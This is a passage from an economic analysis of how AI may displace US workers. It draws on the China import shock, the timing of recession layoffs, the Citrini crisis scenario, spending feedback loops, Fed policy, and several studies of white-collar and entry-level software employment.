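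Displaced workers who find new jobs also typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before, according to research that Korinek and colleagues cite, and the losses fall mainly on those who change occupation. A clerk who used to make $50,000 would lose $5,000 to $10,000 a year. Taking the first offer at that lower pay would keep the unemployment rate down, but the clerk may sensibly stay unemployed longer in the hope of a better one.

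### What happened after imports from China surged

The best-studied recent case of slow adjustment began around 2000, when cheap Chinese imports started to put American makers of furniture, clothing and electronics out of business. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that these imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at the factories' suppliers and at other local businesses.

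That is only 14,000 to 17,000 jobs a month over 12 years. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI slowed US job growth by a similar amount over the past year, 16,000 jobs a month. The imports hardly affected national unemployment at first. It averaged 4.0 percent in 2000 and 4.6 percent in 2007.

Job losses from Chinese imports were concentrated in certain areas and had lasting effects there. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the share of people with jobs was still lower in the hardest-hit areas in 2019, though the surge in imports had leveled off around 2010. *Places versus People* (2025), by the same three economists and two others, followed individual workers. The number of jobs in these areas recovered mainly because young adults and immigrants took new jobs in services such as health care and retail. Few former factory workers moved into those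 jobs. Total employment in an area can therefore recover even if most of the people who lost their jobs do not.

Office automation could follow the same pattern, because it too would permanently shrink a whole kind of work. An insurer that has automated claims processing won't rehire its clerks when business picks up, and those clerks will compete with each other for the other jobs available.

Office workers who lose their jobs may do better than factory workers did, partly because most live near many different employers, while factories were often the main employer in a small town. Education may help too. *The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom et al., 2024) found that areas with well-educated workforces replaced many of their factory jobs with service jobs, while less educated areas that relied on manufacturing replaced few. But many of the new jobs were in research, management and wholesale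 trade, work that AI can now partly do, so there may be far fewer service jobs for people to move into this time.

AI could also affect a larger share of workers. Manufacturing employed about 13 percent of American workers in 2000, while knowledge work employs more than 60 percent today. At the pace Goldman forecasts, AI would displace 125,000 workers a month, although that number includes people who quickly find other jobs, while the China estimates are closer to a net loss. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Fed governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that he saw little displacement so far, but that workers would find it hard to adjust to rapid change and "dislocations might be large".

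Economists mostly estimate the job losses from Chinese imports by comparing areas that faced more import competition with areas that faced less. This shows that some places did worse than others, but it can miss benefits that reached every place, such as cheaper goods, so the national loss may have been smaller than 2 million. The evidence that individual workers adjusted slowly is stronger than the evidence on the national total.

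### People who stop looking

The import surge also shows how poorly the unemployment rate can measure displacement. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) estimated that when imports from China rose by $1,000 per worker in an area over a decade, the share of working-age people with a job fell by 0.77 percentage points. The share who were unemployed rose by only 0.22 points, while the share outside the labor force, neither working nor looking for work, rose by 0.55 points.

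The next table applies that split to a much larger shock, in which 10 million people lose their jobs and don't find new ones. It starts from November 2026, when 6.9 million people were unemployed in a labor force of 170.5 million.

| What the 10 million do | Still looking | Left the labor force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keep looking | 10 million | 0 | 9.9% |
| Same split as after the import surge | 2.9 million | 7.1 million | 6.0% |
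| All stop looking | 0 | 10 million | 4.3% |

The same number of people have lost their jobs in every row, but the unemployment rate ranges from alarming to normal. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected something close to the middle row if AI progressed rapidly, with unemployment at 6 percent and a large fall in participation.

The split after the import surge reflects a whole decade. People usually look for work for a while before they give up, so in the first year or two of an AI shock, more of the displaced workers would count as unemployed. Office workers might also look for longer, since they can do most desk jobs even in poor health. But many are old enough, and have saved enough, to retire early.

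Leaving the labor force can be a normal part of how the workforce adjusts. Korinek and colleagues note that in the past, much of the movement between occupations happened as people entered and left the labor force, rather than through mid-career retraining. This is the gradual adjustment Tabarrok has in mind, but it doesn't help a 45-year-old clerk who loses their job.

Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, is among the officials who think unemployment could rise and labor force participation could fall. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026), she said this could happen during the transition if AI displaces jobs before it creates new ones. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would then be a better guide than the unemployment rate, because it falls when people lose jobs, whether they keep looking for work or give up, and retirement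 has little effect on it.

### Why layoffs may wait for a recession

So far, employers have mostly slowed hiring rather than laid people off, but that could change in the next recession. Lichtenberg described an October 2026 analysis by Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs of how past automation affected jobs over the business cycle. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover.

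Briggs found the same thing in the 25 occupations that earlier technology had hit hard. For every percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose, employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4 percent over five years. A recession that raised unemployment by three points would therefore eliminate about 12 percent of their jobs, on top of those lost to technology anyway.

The recession itself explains some of that. When unemployment rises by a point and the labor force stays the same size, total employment falls by about 1 percent, so employment in the 25 occupations fell roughly four times as much as average. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because mass layoffs of clerks and machine operators help make a recession bad. But the four drops in routine jobs are hard to explain if automation reduces employment at a steady pace.

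In 2025, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, two other Goldman economists, gave a common explanation that companies use recessions to restructure and lay off workers in their less productive areas. Reorganizing is cheaper when business is slow. Suppose automating claims would save an insurer $1 million a year but disrupt its office for months. The disruption might cost $3 million in lost business during a boom, but only $1 million in a slump. If a slump is less than two years away, the insurer does better to wait. Few companies can predict recessions that well, but a manager who is busy and making money can easily put off an unpleasant job. Layoffs also attract less attention when every other company is making them, and a company that is short of cash may have no choice.

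The current calm in the job market is less reassuring if companies are putting off cuts they could already make, because a recession could then bring several years of displacement at once. Suppose a two-year recession brought forward three years of the displacement in Goldman's forecast, or 2.7 percent of workers, and each displaced worker took eight months to find a job. That would add about 0.9 points to unemployment on top of the recession's own effect. Under the same forecast, the increase would be 0.3 points if companies spread the cuts evenly and people found work at the normal pace. The United States has had six recessions since 1980, about one every eight years, which suggests a roughly 40 percent chance that another will start in the next four years.

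AI might not follow the old pattern, in which companies wait for a quiet period to automate. A company can start using a chatbot without rebuilding anything, so it has less reason to wait, and new competitors could push it to automate during a boom. But companies still have the same reasons to wait when automating a job requires a reorganization.

Mericle and Mei pointed out that after the 2001 recession, output and productivity recovered well before employment did. Companies had learned to manage with fewer people. A similar recovery would keep job searches long even after layoffs had stopped.

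### The Citrini scenario

AI could also cause the recession itself, if people who lose their jobs spend less and that costs other people their jobs. The best-known account of how this might happen is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), published in February. It takes the form of a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028, when unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 stock index has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026. Citrini Research calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The events run as follows:

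1. By 2026, AI writes software so well that companies can threaten to build their own programs instead of renewing subscriptions. Software firms have to cut their prices.
2. Software firms lay off staff to protect their profits and spend the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and a customer with 15 percent fewer employees needs 15 percent fewer software licenses.
3. AI assistants start shopping for people and always find the lowest price. Travel sites, delivery apps, card companies and real estate agents lose much of their income.
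4. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. So many people do this that pay falls for the drivers who were already there.
5. These people spend less, and so do former colleagues who fear they will be next. Companies that sell to consumers lose sales and buy more AI to cut costs, which leads to more layoffs.
6. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Software companies default on their loans, which hurts the life insurers that funded them. Stocks crash in November, and lenders begin to worry about mortgages held by people who had excellent jobs when they borrowed.

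In an ordinary recession, companies invest less as sales fall, and eventually they also cut investment in whatever caused the downturn. Citrini Research argues that AI spending would keep growing because it replaces payroll, and calls this "a feedback loop with no natural brake". In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million, so weak sales give it a reason to replace more of its payroll with AI.

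Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo had helped cause that week's fall in the stock market. Fed governor Christopher Waller said the memo overstated the effect on jobs and that AI is "not going to replace us as human beings", according to Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026). His comment is an opinion about AI and doesn't address the feedback loop.

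*2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), by the trading firm Citadel Securities, gave a more detailed reply two days after the memo. It argued that companies adopt new technology slowly and that survey data showed no jump in daily use of AI at work. It also pointed out that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than exists, so the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. That limit is real, but it would take a long time to have an effect if AI were as cheap as Citrini Research assumes. In the memo, an AI agent does the product manager's work for $200 a month, one seventy-fifth of the salary.

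Citadel Securities' main objection is that output can't boom while total spending collapses, because someone buys everything the economy produces. If wages fall and output rises, then consumption by other people, investment, government spending or exports must have risen. This accounting point is a good answer to the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", or output that appears in the statistics but never circulates. It doesn't rule out the rest of the memo's story, in which the boom depends on investment in AI and output falls once the recession begins.

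Citadel Securities also claimed that a lasting slump in demand would require almost complete replacement of human labor, no government response and hardly any new investment. Those conditions are too strict, since the 2008 recession pushed unemployment to 10 percent without any technology having replaced most workers.

Events so far have not followed the memo, in which job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, led by office jobs. The actual number was 7.7 million, and openings rose, led by finance and professional services. The memo's timing was wrong, though the mechanism it describes could still operate later. That mechanism starts with layoffs on a scale that has not occurred.

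### One round of lost spending

Whether anything slows the loop depends partly on the amounts involved. Suppose AI puts a million office workers who each earned $80,000 a year out of work for a year.

- They lose 1 million × $80,000 = $80 billion in wages.
- If savings and other earners in the household cover half of that, they spend $40 billion less.
- US output is about $32 trillion a year and 164 million people have jobs, so each job goes with roughly $200,000 of output. A $40 billion cut in spending therefore costs about 200,000 jobs.

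The 200,000 people in the second group also cut back. If they are cooks and shop assistants earning $40,000, they lose $8 billion in wages. They have less in savings, so they might spend $6 billion less, which eliminates another 30,000 jobs. The next round eliminates fewer than 5,000. In total, the original million job losses cause about 235,000 more.

With these numbers, the loop slows down quickly. It would keep growing only if each lost job reduced spending by more than $200,000, two and a half times the lost salary. For this channel alone to raise unemployment from 4.0 to 10.2 percent by June 2028, AI would have to put about 8.6 million people out of work directly and keep them out of work. That is a net loss of nearly half a million jobs a month, starting now.

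Fear of layoffs could reduce spending more than the layoffs themselves. About 100 million people do knowledge work, and at $80,000 each they would earn $8 trillion a year. If those who still had jobs saved an extra 1 percent of their pay in case they were laid off too, spending would fall by $80 billion, twice the cut made by those who had lost their jobs. That would eliminate another 400,000 jobs.

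The memo's figures depend on something like this. Citrini Research says that white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending, meaning spending on things people could do without. It also says that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would reduce such spending by 3 to 4 percent. But if 2 percent of those workers stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. The rest of the fall has to come from people who still have jobs, unless the people laid off were much richer than their colleagues. They might be, since the memo says the top tenth of earners account for about half of all consumer spending.

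High earners who lose their jobs can live on savings for two or three quarters, so their spending holds up at first and then drops, and retail sales would show the problem late. People who find new jobs at 10 to 20 percent less than they used to earn will also spend less for years. The product manager in the memo took a 75 percent pay cut, which is far outside the usual range.

The arithmetic leaves out banks and the stock market. Lost wages alone can't explain either the 2008 recession or the one in the memo. If lenders stopped lending or share prices fell by a third, spending would fall much further, and the loop could become as severe as Citrini Research describes. AI would then have set off a financial crisis, and its size would depend on how much debt relied on the old incomes for repayment.

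### What could replace the lost spending

A company that cuts its payroll uses the money in other ways. In Citrini Research's example, a company saves $30 million on payroll. It pays half to AI suppliers and keeps the rest as profit or passes it on in lower prices. If the same proportions apply to the million office workers, AI suppliers receive an extra $40 billion and the companies have $40 billion left over.

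The next table shows how much of the initial $40 billion cut in spending this could offset within a year. In the fast case, AI suppliers spend all their extra income, but half goes on imports such as chips from Taiwan. Companies pass half of their gain on to customers, who spend 80 percent of it. In the slow case, suppliers use their extra income to cover past losses, and companies save their gain. All these shares are assumptions.

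| Change in yearly spending | Fast offsets | Slow offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers cut back | −$40 billion | −$40 billion |
| Unemployment insurance | +$6.5 billion | +$6.5 billion |
| AI suppliers spend more in the US | +$20 billion | 0 |
| Customers spend what they save | +$16 billion | 0 |
| Total | +$2.5 billion | −$33.5 billion |

If the offsets work quickly, they cover the whole loss, but nobody can be sure they will work that quickly. Even if they do, they would not make up for an extra 1 percent of saving by everyone else in knowledge work.

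Unemployment insurance replaces a smaller share of pay for office workers than for most people, because states cap the weekly payment. The table assumes $500 a week for 26 weeks, the usual limit, which replaces about a sixth of a year's pay for someone who earned $80,000. The payments would stop around the time many households' savings were running out. Longer benefits, like those Anthropic proposes for 10 percent unemployment, would help most at that point. Displaced workers also pay less tax, so the money they have to spend falls by less than their wages. In the short run, the bigger deficit that results supports spending, although Citrini Research treats the fall in tax revenue as part of the crisis.

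Citadel Securities puts a lot of weight on lower prices, which help everyone who still has an income, but for now AI is pushing some prices up. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reported that data center construction had raised demand for chips, electricity and copper, and that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (Flight, 2026), also from Citadel Securities, had warned of this in February. Legal advice and insurance may eventually get cheaper, but only if competition makes companies pass on their savings, while laid-off workers cut their spending immediately.

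Higher profits add less to consumer spending than higher wages do, because owners of capital spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. Citadel Securities concedes this but notes that companies can invest the profits and governments can tax them. Workers' share of income had already fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters.

AI investment is the largest offset today and also the biggest risk. In February, Citadel Securities put it at $650 billion a year, or 2 percent of GDP. If it fell by half, spending would drop by $325 billion, as much as if about 8 million office workers lost their jobs and cut back. Part of that drop would fall on imports, since much of the equipment comes from abroad. Even so, a collapse in AI investment seems more likely to cause a recession in the next few years than a collapse in spending by people whom AI has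 replaced.

Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in a speech on November 16, 2026 that if the returns on AI disappoint investors, share prices could fall, the economy could slow and unemployment could rise. Goldman's findings make that more worrying because companies would enter a recession with AI tools that work well enough to replace some of their staff, even if those tools had not earned enough to satisfy the people who paid for the data centers.

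### Whether interest rate cuts would help

The Fed normally responds to rising unemployment by cutting interest rates, which encourages people and companies to borrow and spend. Cook doubts that this would work well against unemployment caused by AI. In a normal recession, workers lose their jobs because people are buying less, and lower rates help by raising spending. In a productivity boom, companies may be selling plenty and still need fewer clerks. Extra spending would then mostly raise prices, and the Fed would have to choose between higher unemployment and higher inflation. Cook thinks education and workforce programs are better suited to the problem.

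Citrini Research reaches much the same conclusion. In its scenario, rate cuts could calm financial markets, but they wouldn't make a $180,000 product manager worth hiring again.

Both are right about the clerks and managers whom AI replaces directly, but less so about everyone else. In the worked example, 235,000 people lose their jobs because others cut back on spending. This is ordinary weak demand, so lower interest rates could bring most of those jobs back. Lower rates would also help some displaced office workers indirectly, because builders, restaurants and hospitals hire more people when demand is strong, which makes it easier to change occupation. The help would be limited if few office workers can make that move.

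How much rate cuts help therefore depends on what goes wrong. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes three scenarios from Warsh's speech, which he offered as illustrations, not forecasts. In the best case, growth speeds up and nearly everyone who wants a job has one, so the Fed has nothing to fix. In another, growth is strong but automation pushes unemployment above its normal level, the case that worries Cook. In the third, investment collapses, and rate cuts are best suited to that case.

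Even then, the Fed might hesitate. Inflation has been above its 2 percent target for five years, and in September 2026 the Fed raised rates for the first time in three years, according to *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026). Its policymakers projected no cuts through 2027. In October, the Fed kept its main rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, though two members, including Cook, voted to raise it, according to *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (Rainey, 2026). After inflation rose again that month, many officials signaled support for further increases, according to Rugaber.

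A serious recession would probably bring inflation down and change their minds. But the Fed would have less than four percentage points to cut before its rate reached zero. In 2007 it started from 5.25 percent and cut almost to zero within 15 months, and unemployment still rose to 10 percent.

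## What white-collar employment data show so far

Unemployment has not risen more among the workers most exposed to AI than among other workers, but the US economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. These findings could mean that AI has slowed hiring a little, or that hiring has slowed for other reasons and AI has had almost no effect.

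### The mix of occupations

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the mix of occupations would change unusually fast. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for such a change in the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, describes a broadly stable labor market over the 33 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

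Those 33 months ended around August 2025, before today's AI agents existed. The mix of occupations is also a coarse measure. If a million office workers had moved into jobs in kitchens and care homes, only 0.6 percent of US workers would have changed occupation. Over three years, a shift that small would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary growth and decline of occupations. The Yale result is good evidence against mass replacement by mid-2025, but not against a slower effect.

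### Unemployment among exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, looked directly for people who had lost work. Their measure, observed exposure, covers the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task counts if a language model could in theory double its speed and people already use Claude for it at work often enough. Tasks where Claude only assists get half weight, as in the measure Korinek and colleagues use. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

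Suppose a claims clerk spends 40 percent of the week on letters that Claude writes automatically, 20 percent on policy questions that Claude helps answer, and the rest on the phone. The clerk's job would score 50 percent.

Most actual scores are far below what is feasible. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics, scored zero.

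Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers whose exposure score was zero. Since late 2022 the rate has risen slightly more for the exposed group, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. McCrory found the same result in a July 2026 update, reported by Lichtenberg. Both researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits from reassuring results, but other economists can check the work because the household survey is public and the company publishes its exposure scores.

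A bigger concern is that the two groups differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. The exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average before ChatGPT appeared, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. If something else hurt low-paid workers during these years, comparing the two groups could hide some of the harm from AI.

The hiring data are less reassuring. Each month, about 2 percent of people aged 22 to 25 start a new job in an occupation unexposed to AI, and that rate has held steady. The rate at which they start jobs in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's launch is 14 percent lower than in 2022, a drop that is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such decline. Some of the young people not hired into these occupations may have stayed in their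 old jobs, found different work or gone back to school, but studies of payroll records also point to weaker employment of young people in exposed jobs.

### Jobs at high risk of substitution

*AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, June 2026), a European Central Bank study, found a much larger difference by counting jobs instead of unemployed people. It used an index of substitution risk, which is lower for jobs where AI is more likely to help the worker. For example, a programmer and a computer science teacher have the same exposure to AI, but the teacher has a lower risk of being replaced.

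Between 2019 and 2025, US employment in high-risk occupations, such as economist and graphic designer, fell by more than 4 percent on average, while employment in low-risk occupations, such as electrician and high school teacher, rose by 13 percent. Moder and Pommer found that employment growth was about 15 percentage points lower in high-risk occupations after allowing for differences between industries. The high-risk share of all US jobs fell from 35 to 33 percent, a shift of roughly 3 million jobs.

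Moder and Pommer attribute the difference to AI, but their evidence for that is weak. Their comparison starts in 2019, and high-risk jobs were already falling behind before ChatGPT appeared, though the gap has widened faster since. The study doesn't measure whether employers in these fields adopted AI. They also cite research showing that the jobs most exposed to generative AI tend to be ones people can do from home, so the spread of remote work could explain part of the difference.

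The study also found no significant difference in wage growth between high-risk and low-risk jobs, which is another reason for doubt. If employers suddenly wanted far fewer people in an occupation, its pay should eventually fall behind pay in other occupations, although wages often take years to adjust.

### The missing 1.5 million jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that supports retraining, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment past 2019 and compared it with actual employment. The trend implied about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual number was about 31.9 million, according to Irwin and Brown. The white-collar jobs counted here are a much narrower group than the 100 million people in knowledge work.

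White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The RAISE US report attributes the decline to workers "not being hired in the first place". RAISE US has a stake in the subject, since its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

The estimate of missing jobs depends heavily on the assumed trend. The next table shows how the estimate changes if we assume slower trend growth in white-collar employment after 2019.

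| Growth after 2019, compared with the 2005–2019 trend | Missing jobs |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.5 million |
| 0.2 percentage points a year slower | 1.0 million |
| 0.4 percentage points a year slower | 0.6 million |
| 0.65 percentage points a year slower | about zero |

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* names pandemic over-hiring and higher interest rates as other possible causes. Over-hiring can explain why employment fell after April 2023, but not why it is so far below the trend. Companies that had hired too many people would cut back to the number they needed, which should bring employment back to about the trend line. White-collar employment was about 32.6 million in April 2023. If the trend rises by 300,000 jobs a year, the trend level that month was about 32.35 million, so a return to trend would account for only 250,000 of the 700,000 jobs lost since then.

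Interest rates fit the timing better. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 percent by mid-2023, just as white-collar employment peaked. Higher borrowing costs quickly affect technology start-ups and mortgage lenders. But the rate is now about 1.5 points below its peak and white-collar employment hasn't recovered, so borrowing costs probably aren't the whole explanation. The rise in job openings in finance and professional services during 2026 may be the start of a delayed recovery.

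Slower labor force growth explains very little of the change in white-collar employment. The labor force grew by about 0.65 percent a year from 2005 to 2019, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages. Had it kept growing at that pace, it would now be about 171.6 million instead of 170.5 million. White-collar work's share of that 1.1 million shortfall is about 200,000 jobs. Employers outside white-collar work also added 4.4 million workers during the same period.

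AI probably explains less than half of the gap of 1.5 million jobs. The decline began in April 2023, when employers used AI too little for it to have been the cause. Korinek and colleagues' formula implies that AI had cut knowledge employment by about half a percent by mid-2026. Even if the effect were three times as strong in these white-collar jobs, it would account for only about 500,000 of them. Goldman estimates that AI slowed job growth by 16,000 a month, or about 190,000 jobs over a year.

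Job postings offer somewhat better evidence of an AI effect, because they allow a comparison between industries. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed. But heavy users of AI, such as technology and finance companies, are also sensitive to interest rates.

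### How slower hiring can fit all these findings

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims clerks and replaces the 100 who leave each year. If it starts hiring only 80 a year, it will have 940 clerks after three years.

None of the clerks has lost a job to AI, so unemployment among former clerks doesn't rise. A count of jobs like the European Central Bank's would show a 6 percent decline. If the number of clerks had been growing by 1 percent a year, a comparison with the trend would show about 90 fewer jobs than expected. If the 60 people who were never hired found work elsewhere, total unemployment would not change.

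The missing 1.5 million jobs amount to about 35,000 a month since April 2023, which is less than 1 percent of monthly hiring.

The studies also sort occupations differently. Moder and Pommer's high-risk group covers a third of US jobs and includes some warehouse work, such as order picking, because their index counts older kinds of AI as well as language models. Massenkoff and McCrory's scores depend on what people do with Claude. A study by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization (EIG 2025), used five exposure measures from four papers, which reduces the risk that a result depends on one way of sorting jobs.

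### What executives report and expect

More than 90 percent of executives surveyed in four countries, including the United States, said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) drew on these surveys, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026.

Executives expect somewhat more change in the next three years, with AI cutting employment at their companies by an average of 0.7 percent. About two thirds of that cut would come from hiring fewer people. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* shows that about 60 percent of executives expect no effect, about 15 percent expect a cut of less than 5 percent, and about 5 percent expect a larger one. Employees are more optimistic and expect AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5 percent.

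A 0.7 percent cut in jobs across the US economy would eliminate about 1.1 million jobs over three years, or 32,000 a month. If each person affected took the usual four months or so to find other work, unemployment would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. The executives' forecast is therefore close to the view that AI will barely raise unemployment.

Executives know their own hiring plans, so their answers are useful for the next year but are a weaker guide to 2029. The surveys were done before companies had seen the much stronger models of 2026, and executives who expect to keep all their staff may not foresee losing customers to a rival that uses AI. The surveys also leave out companies that don't exist yet, which could add jobs.

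Headcounts can stay stable even as AI raises productivity. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that AI had already raised labor productivity, with larger gains expected in 2026. A company can use such gains to produce more with the same staff or let its staff shrink as people leave.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

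Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. The table takes total job cuts from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and AI job cuts from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
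| All announced job cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share of all cuts | 4.7% | 20.6% |

AI's share of announced job cuts rose so sharply partly because other cuts fell by half. More than half of the drop in total cuts came from government, which had announced nearly 300,000 cuts in the same months of 2025. Cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1 percent of the number of people who normally become unemployed each month.

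The monthly figures vary too much to track AI's effect on jobs. Employers attributed 1,265 job cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November. One company may account for much of that increase. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio reached 15,790 that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's, the November AI total includes jobs that will exist for years.

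Nobody checks the reasons that employers give. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Another may cut staff to help pay for data centers, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs even though it isn't doing the work of the people laid off. Companies also have a motive to keep quiet about AI, since customers and politicians may object to replacing people with software. The count also leaves out slower hiring, which is the most likely effect of AI so far.

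Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Insurers employ many people to process documents and claims, work where one would expect AI to replace people early.

### The falling share of income paid to workers

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from production in the United States. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

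Automation would reduce this share, but the decline began long before companies could use generative AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives figures for a related measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor share, which fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The 2000 figure comes from a 2017 publication and may have been revised since, which would change the size of the fall.

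AI also does too little work to explain most of the decline. If it does 1.4 percent of the economy's work, three quarters of that in place of people, and no new tasks have appeared, the labor share would be about half a percentage point lower than without AI. The bureau's measure of the labor share fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026 alone. Todd's higher figure for AI use, 5.7 percent, would raise the possible effect to a little over 2 points, but only if most of the AI assistance included in that figure had replaced workers.

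Profits, which rose by $400.9 billion, or 9 percent, in the second quarter, are a more direct explanation for the fall in the labor share. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) links the fall to output growing faster than wages. Workers have less power to demand a raise when few companies are hiring, and pay often takes months to catch up with fast-rising prices.

The AI boom could also lower workers' share of gross domestic income without replacing anyone. Companies that sell chips and computing power can earn very large profits while employing relatively few people. Gross domestic income also includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, which grows as companies buy more chips and software that last only a few years.

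### How large an effect would show up

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among the most exposed workers, relative to unexposed workers. The most exposed group is a quarter of the workforce, or about 41 million people, so AI could have put some 400,000 of them out of work without the method clearly detecting it. The table shows how much different increases in that group's unemployment rate would add to the national rate.

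| Rise among the most exposed quarter | Added to national unemployment | Would the comparison detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 0.1 points | No |
| 1 point | 0.2 points | Barely |
| 3 points | 0.7 points | Yes |
| 40 points | 9 points | Yes |

The top row matches Goldman's estimate of AI's effect on unemployment so far, assuming all the harm fell on the exposed group. A 3-point rise would double the group's unemployment rate, as the 2007–2009 recession did for the whole country. The last row shows the effect of laying off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce. EIG's 2025 statement that "we have all the data we need" to tell whether AI was causing significant job losses is true of losses as large as those in the bottom two rows, but not of an effect the size of Goldman's estimate.

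Some kinds of harm would be hard to detect even if they were larger. If displaced office workers took jobs that cooks and drivers would otherwise have had, unemployment would rise in both groups and the difference between them could stay the same. Comparing the two groups' unemployment also leaves out graduates looking for a first job. Data on new hires can include them, but the household survey contains few people aged 22 to 25 who start a job each month. A 14 percent fall in their hiring into exposed occupations was barely distinguishable from chance, so a 5 percent fall would probably have gone unnoticed.

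## Entry-level software jobs

Payroll records cover far more young workers than the household survey does. At a large sample of US companies, they show that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while the number of more experienced developers grew. AI is an obvious possible cause because coding is among the work it does best. But the United States had a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, and job ads in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall months before ChatGPT appeared.

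### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. It follows a fixed set of those clients from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Acemoglu also used, and compares workers of different ages.

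Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). More experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

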